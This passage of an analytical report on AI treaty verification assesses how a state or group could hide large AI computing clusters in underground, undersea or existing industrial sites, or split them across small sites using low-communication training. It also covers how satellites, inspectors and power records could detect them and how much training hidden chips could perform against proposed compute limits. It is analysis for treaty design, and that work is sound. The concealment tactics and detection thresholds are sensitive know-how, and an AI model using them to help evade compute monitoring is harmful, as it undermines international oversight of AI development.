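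The best place to hide an AI data centre is inside an ordinary one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) argues that AI chips don't look very different from other chips, and that a state could fairly easily hide the difference in cooling. Some H100s are air-cooled. Newer racks need liquid cooling, so the operator would have to install pipes indoors, and might leave much of the floor empty because each rack uses so much power, but neither change would be visible from outside. With chips as efficient as Narvik's, a data centre of about 42 MW could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents.

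An operator that replaced a site's ordinary servers with AI chips would have to move its customers' websites and company databases elsewhere or lose them. The site's power use would also rise closer to its limit and vary less between day and night. An inspector with access to business and electricity records could detect these changes, but no satellite could measure them.

A declared AI data centre could also contain a secret part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking designs and inspecting buildings during construction to make sure they contain no hidden rooms or piping. It also suggests using suppliers' documents, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides its chips. A hidden room with 10 MW of chips would need 10 MW of cooling, so an inspector could compare the heat leaving the building with the power the declared machines use.

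Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider 100,000 difficult. They don't give separate estimates for each setting, and they call active concealment under-investigated. The upper end of their range is most plausible in an existing data centre, where the builder needs to add the least.

### Sites built before monitoring began

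Building before a treaty takes effect helps conceal a site most when construction would be the main sign of it. Building an undersea site early removes the best chance of detecting it. Teague and colleagues note that a cable would leave no distinctive sign if it were laid before monitoring began or looked like ordinary commercial work. Repair ships might still expose the site later.

The advantage is smaller underground because satellites have already recorded much of the evidence. Analysts could search the free Sentinel-2 archive, which goes back to 2015, for heaps of rock that appeared where no mine or tunnel was supposed to be. Old mines are the exception because their heaps long predate AI chips.

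In an existing factory or data centre, there is little construction to see at any date. The advantage there is that inspection is harder. Inspectors can look behind every wall of a new building before it is closed up, but in an old one they have to search for rooms that the owner may have left off the plans.

The table gives rough judgements of how likely each observer is to find a 100 MW site. These judgements assume that the inspector can visit suspect places and the domestic controller is not helping the builder.

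| Setting | Built | Outside observer | Inspector | Domestic controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | Before monitoring | Fair: old images, warm water at the outlet | Good: power records, then a visit | Very good: traces the power line |
| Underground | After | Good, except in an old or working mine | Very good | Very good |
| Underwater | Before monitoring | Poor, until ships come for repairs | Good with sonar surveys, poor without | Very good: finds the cable on shore |
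| Underwater | After | Good: tracks shipyards and cable ships | Very good | Very good |
| Inside industry | Before monitoring | Poor | Good: compares power with output | Good, if its officials are honest |
| Inside industry | After | Poor to fair: may notice new coolers | Good | Good, if its officials are honest |

The outside observer's results vary the most. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that satellites and intelligence can show the broad shape of another state's activities, such as its investment in computing or power, but not reliably what its computers are doing. They could therefore reveal a power line into a mountain, but not reliably the use of 100 MW for computing inside a smelter that has drawn 400 MW for thirty years.

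For an inspector, the host's cooperation matters more than the setting. A cluster on a military base could be visible but closed to inspectors, so Scher and Thiergart advise states not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. The risk is greatest for sites that already exist when the treaty is signed, because a state can claim that the base has always been secret.

Once a treaty tracks new chips, even a hidden site that started early can't replace old or broken ones without stealing or smuggling them. But better training methods can make its existing chips more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls about threefold each year. At that rate, two years from now 100,000 H100-equivalents could do what takes 900,000 today. A treaty that also restricted research might slow this improvement.

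A group hiding from its own government gains much less by starting early, because the utility still has the connection request and the port authority still has the cable permit, and a later government inherits both records.

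## Splitting the project into small sites, and the cost in training compute

A builder who can't hide a 100 MW facility could divide the chips among many small buildings, each of which would need only ordinary cooling equipment and an ordinary electricity supply. But each additional site gives searchers another chance to find one, and training a single model over slow links between sites wastes some of the chips' computing.

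### Where detection breaks down

The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings of the main search methods at four facility sizes, with and without attempts to hide the site. Below 10,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment and electricity load start to look ordinary.

| Method | What it needs from the host | Concealment | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Nothing | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
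| Satellites | Nothing | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Use of its airspace | None | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Use of its airspace | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power records | Cooperation of its utilities | None | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Power records | Cooperation of its utilities | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

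The ratings for undisguised sites are based on some evidence, although the 10 MW limit for satellites comes only from Clymer's classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten had no tests of concealment to draw on, so their ratings for disguised sites are judgements. They also leave out consumer graphics cards and don't examine how two rival states would check each other's enforcement.

The verdict "fails" seems too pessimistic for a domestic controller looking for 100 kW sites in power records. Malaysia's utility found thousands of illegal bitcoin mines that probably used about 75 kW each, though it detected most of them because they were stealing power.

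The satellite limit depends on cooling equipment, so it is a limit on power rather than on the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten convert it to chips at about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. With chips as efficient as those that Epoch AI expects at Microsoft's Narvik site, 10 MW of IT power would support about 28,000 H100-equivalents.

### How many chips could be missing

A hidden project can't use more chips than exist outside the known facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI traced to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

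Epoch AI's newest site data allow a rough update of the bound, although they don't include a new count of chips without a known owner. Epoch's map now covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The mapped sites have more than 15 GW of IT power. At about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, the world total would be around 33 million H100-equivalents, with a range of roughly 20 to 50 million because the 46% is uncertain. If one chip in twenty is still unaccounted for, as in the older figures, the bound is now about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so it may well have risen even though the map has improved.

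According to Epoch AI, the facilities on the map range from just under 50 MW to more than 1,000 MW, so the map provides little information about small sites.

The bound is weak against a government. Analysts can know which company owns a chip without knowing where the chip is, and a government could order its own companies to hand over chips that analysts have already traced to them. The bound is far too high for a private group, because no group could collect all the untraced chips in the world.

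### One discovery among many sites

If searchers have an independent chance p of finding each of N sites, the chance that they find at least one is:

*chance of at least one discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

For 20 sites with a 5% chance each:

*1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64*

Splitting therefore helps the builder only if small sites are much harder to find than a large one. Suppose searchers have a 60% chance of finding a single site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Ten sites of 1,000 are safer only if the chance of finding each one is below 8.8%, and a hundred sites of 100 only if it is below 0.9%.

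An outside observer relying on satellite images might well do worse than that. But if a domestic controller has even a 10% chance of finding each 100 kW site, its chance of missing all 100 sites is about 1 in 38,000.

Real discoveries aren't independent, and whether assuming independence makes the estimate too high or too low depends on what the sites share. Sites built to one design share its weaknesses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the searchers' method works on this design. If it works, they have a 10% chance of finding each site, and otherwise they have none. The average is still 5% per site, but the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is 44%, compared with 64% if discoveries were independent.

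Shared people and suppliers have the opposite effect. Somebody has to order the chips, pay the bills and run the training software, and that person may know about every site. If there is a 30% chance that a central leak exposes the project, the total rises to 75%:

*1 − 0.70 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.75*

Finding the first site also makes the others easier to find. Inspectors there can learn who supplied the chillers, which shell company signed the lease and where the network cable leads.

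*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a cheating state fails if it slips up once, so defenders can combine many imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk. This holds if one discovery is enough to make other states act. Finding a room with 100 smuggled chips might not be enough, because the government could blame a local criminal. For very small sites, the formula therefore gives the chance of finding a first clue, which may not prove a violation.

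### Slow links and idle chips

In ordinary synchronous training, the chips exchange results after every step. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produces 1.6 trillion bits of updates per step at 16 bits each. Sending these updates over a link of 5 gigabits per second (Gb/s) takes 320 seconds. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 97% of the time.

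Companies that train openly across several sites can buy faster links. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a link of 136,000 Gb/s over 83 km of dedicated fibre, which could carry the same updates in 12 milliseconds. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions because the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. A secret project would struggle to lay such links without attracting attention.

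Low-communication training reduces the traffic instead. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average the changes they have made and use the average to update a shared model, from which they all continue. For the 100-billion-parameter example, the share of time that the chips spend computing becomes:

*exchange every step: 10 ÷ (10 + 320) = 3%*

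*exchange every 100 steps: 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 320) = 76%*

*the same, with 4 bits per number: 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 80) = 93%*

A later version sends one part of the model at a time while the chips keep working, which can prevent most of the remaining delay from slowing training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the combined reduction in bandwidth at about a hundredfold.

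The trained model is somewhat worse because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by eight separate workers over 0.1 Gb/s links. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better.

| Steps between exchanges | Time spent computing | Perplexity |
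|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.7 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.2 |

The original DiLoCo study reported only a small loss at 500 steps, so the damage depends on the set-up. These were short runs of 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments), which may make the damage look worse.

More sites also reduce quality. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one site to eight costs as much as losing a third of the computing, a penalty of 1.5. If the same factor applies to every further eightfold increase:

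*compute penalty ≈ N⁰·¹⁹⁵*

This gives 1.6 for 10 sites, 1.8 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. It gives 6 for 10,000 sites, but that figure is an extrapolation, because nobody has trained a large model on close to that many.

### The largest runs so far

The table lists published runs that used these methods. A standard rule gives the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

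| Run | Model | Training data | Where it ran | Operations | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Several sites over the internet | 3 × 10²³ | Not published |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
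| Google DeepMind (2026) | 12 billion | Not published | Four US regions | Not published | Not published |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how volunteers lent servers with Nvidia B200s, trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds. Each group sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, with 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position:

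*(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) = 146*

The updates were therefore 146 times smaller than full ones. Each group stored what it had left out and added it to later updates.

The reported time is hard to reconcile with the reported link speeds. A compressed update is about 16 gigabits, and each group had to download up to 19 of them. At the stated limit of 0.5 Gb/s, the downloads would take ten minutes, and the chips would compute for only about two thirds of the time. The figures would roughly fit if the limit applied to each of a group's eight chips. Either way, an ordinary business connection of a few gigabits per second would be enough.

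On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Meta's Llama 2, a model of similar size trained conventionally on almost twice as much data, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and training data have improved since, which weakens the comparison. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that Covenant-72B had scored 61.1% a trillion tokens into the same run, so a good part of the final score probably comes from the higher-quality data used at the end. No controlled comparison exists at this size.

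Google's test is closer to what a state could do, because one organisation ran all the machines. Google DeepMind (2026) trained its model over links of 2–5 Gb/s and finished more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. The company's paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the method, in which each group of chips trains at its own speed and a central program combines updates from whichever groups are ready. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way did about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. These results don't rule out the penalty of 1.3 that the formula gives for four sites, because 30% more computing usually changes a benchmark score very little.

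Splitting can recover some lost time, because a chip failure stops only one group. In Google's simulation of 150,000 chips, dividing them into 16 groups raised the share of useful time from 88% to 99%. The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year. Meta's experience with Llama 3 implies about one failure per chip every six years, so the real gain at that size would be smaller. For the same reason, a raid on one site would not stop the others.

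In December 2025, Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet used a thousand times less computing than the largest conventional runs. The computing used in internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. Covenant-72B used about as much computing as the largest internet runs in that comparison, so the twentyfold growth did not continue into early 2026. Volunteer projects are limited mainly by a lack of chips, however, and a government that had diverted 100,000 chips would not have that problem.

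### Training by trial and error

Reinforcement learning suits small sites better than ordinary training does. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts can come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, so most machines only need to send back text and occasionally download a new version. INTELLECT-2, the largest run of this kind that Epoch AI lists, used more than 800 groups of machines to improve a model of 32 billion parameters. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as the training, so about 80% of the computing could happen almost anywhere.

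Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* is mostly reassuring, but treats this as the main exception. In it, Heim and Pilz argue that a secret network of small sites would still need traceable money and chips, and so much fibre that the construction would be easy to notice. Their argument about chips is still strong, but the one about fibre is now weak, because Google managed with 2–5 Gb/s, which existing connections between data centres can largely provide.

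### Staff, memory and new traces

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100s.

At Meta's failure rate, a site with 5,000 H100s would have an interruption every ten hours, so it needs technicians nearby. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees per site, or 100 for twenty sites. A travelling team could be smaller, but its members would know where all the sites are. Money is less of an obstacle, because computing equipment accounts for about 70% of the cost in Epoch AI's model. Even if everything else cost 50% more at small sites, the total would rise by only 15%.

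Memory limits how small the sites can be. In DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model and the data structures needed to train it, which typically take about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 535 billion parameters needs about 8.6 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 100 H100s. The project could divide the model among the sites, but the sites would then have to exchange data constantly. Pluralis Research has done this over the internet with models of about 8 billion parameters by compressing the data up to a hundredfold.

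Splitting also creates a trace that a single site doesn't have. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a training run's distinctive traffic normally stays on the facility's internal network, where no outsider can see it. In a split project, this traffic has to travel between sites. A domestic controller with access to telephone and internet companies could look for a group of addresses that exchange equal amounts of encrypted data at regular intervals. Spreading the transfers out evenly would weaken the pattern, and company backups can look similar.

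Splitting the project into small sites makes its power swings harder to notice. The chips within each site still compute in step, but the sites are no longer synchronized with one another, and their swings reach the grid at different places.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting the speed of the links between groups of, for example, 128 chips in declared data centres, so that text can get out but training updates can't. Compressing the updates makes such a limit harder to set. Covenant-72B's groups sent an average of only about 12 megabits per second each, enough to carry 400,000 tokens of text a second. A lower limit could still work, since 128 chips answering users would normally produce far less text than that, but inspectors can impose it only on chips they know about.

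### What hidden chips could train

Many training runs use 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half its 8-bit rate. If 10,000 H100-equivalents ran for 180 days and achieved 40% of that:

*10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 180 × 86,400 s ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations*

With 8-bit numbers, the total could be up to twice as high. It could also be much lower, because 40% utilization is a good result. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for any one token. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the training run uses 11 Nvidia GB200 racks for about three months to perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 18% of what the chips could do with 16-bit numbers. At the same utilization, 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform about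 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 180 days.

Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of operations. Aaron Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, and both Miotti's group and Aguirre at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden project would take to reach each limit at 40% utilisation, assuming that splitting the work across sites causes no loss of efficiency.

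| H100-equivalents | Operations in 180 days | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 × 10²³ | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A lower compute limit therefore requires inspectors to find much smaller projects and sites. To enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations, they mainly have to find projects with about 100,000 H100-equivalents or more. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴, they have to find sites with 1,000 or fewer, and Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites as useless for sites of that size. Marin's racks hold about 2,000 H100-equivalents and need around 1.7 MW of IT power, yet the run passes 10²⁴ operations in little more than a month.

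Scher and colleagues seem to have expected this problem, because their proposal would also monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, which 100 H100s could reach in 29 days.

Epoch AI's penalty implies that splitting 10,000 H100-equivalents into 100 sites would reduce the total useful operations from 6 × 10²⁵ to about 2.5 × 10²⁵. That is still about 25 times the strictest limit.

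The same project would be far behind the largest developers. Epoch AI's comparison implies that Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, took roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they now use about 6 × 10²⁷. That figure is plausible because a site with a million H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 has, could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days with 8-bit numbers at 30% utilisation. In half a year, 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could therefore perform about 1% of the operations in a frontier run, and 100,000 could perform about 10%.

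### A shrinking signature and a growing frontier

Training methods improve, so one per cent of the frontier's computing can achieve more than that share suggests. At the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Scher and Thiergart cite, 6 × 10²⁵ operations today achieve what would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁷ in early 2024, more than any developer used at the time.

*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports an example of such a gain. The Marin project's newer recipe, which uses only part of the model for each token, trains 3.6 times faster in practice than its earlier one. The theoretical gain was 6.7 times, but almost half of it was lost when running on real hardware. The earlier recipe may not have been the best available, so the comparison doesn't establish a yearly rate of improvement for the whole field.

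Better chips reduce the power needed by a further factor of about 1.6 a year. The next table covers the case in which both trends continue and the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year. That rate is close to the four- to fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports for 2010 to 2024.

| IT power needed for | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
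|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed result, with today's chips | 10 MW | 3.3 MW | 1.1 MW | 0.4 MW |
| A fixed result, with new chips every year | 10 MW | 2.1 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.1 MW |
| A run that matches the frontier | 1 GW | 3.1 GW | 9.8 GW | 31 GW |

A project that needs 10 MW today could fit into a shipping container in three years if its builder can still buy new chips. A treaty that tracked new chips would force the builder to keep using old ones, so the site would shrink more slowly.

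The 31 GW figure is better read as a sign that current growth can't last much longer. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, but also works through a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. At that scale, even a project with no need for secrecy may have to split, and nobody could hide a project that large.

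Whether a hidden project has to keep up with this growth depends on what other projects do. Without a treaty, a fixed stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 1% of the frontier to 0.2% in a year, even though better methods would let it train stronger models. If a treaty limited all declared projects to 10²⁴ operations, the same chips would exceed that limit in three days.
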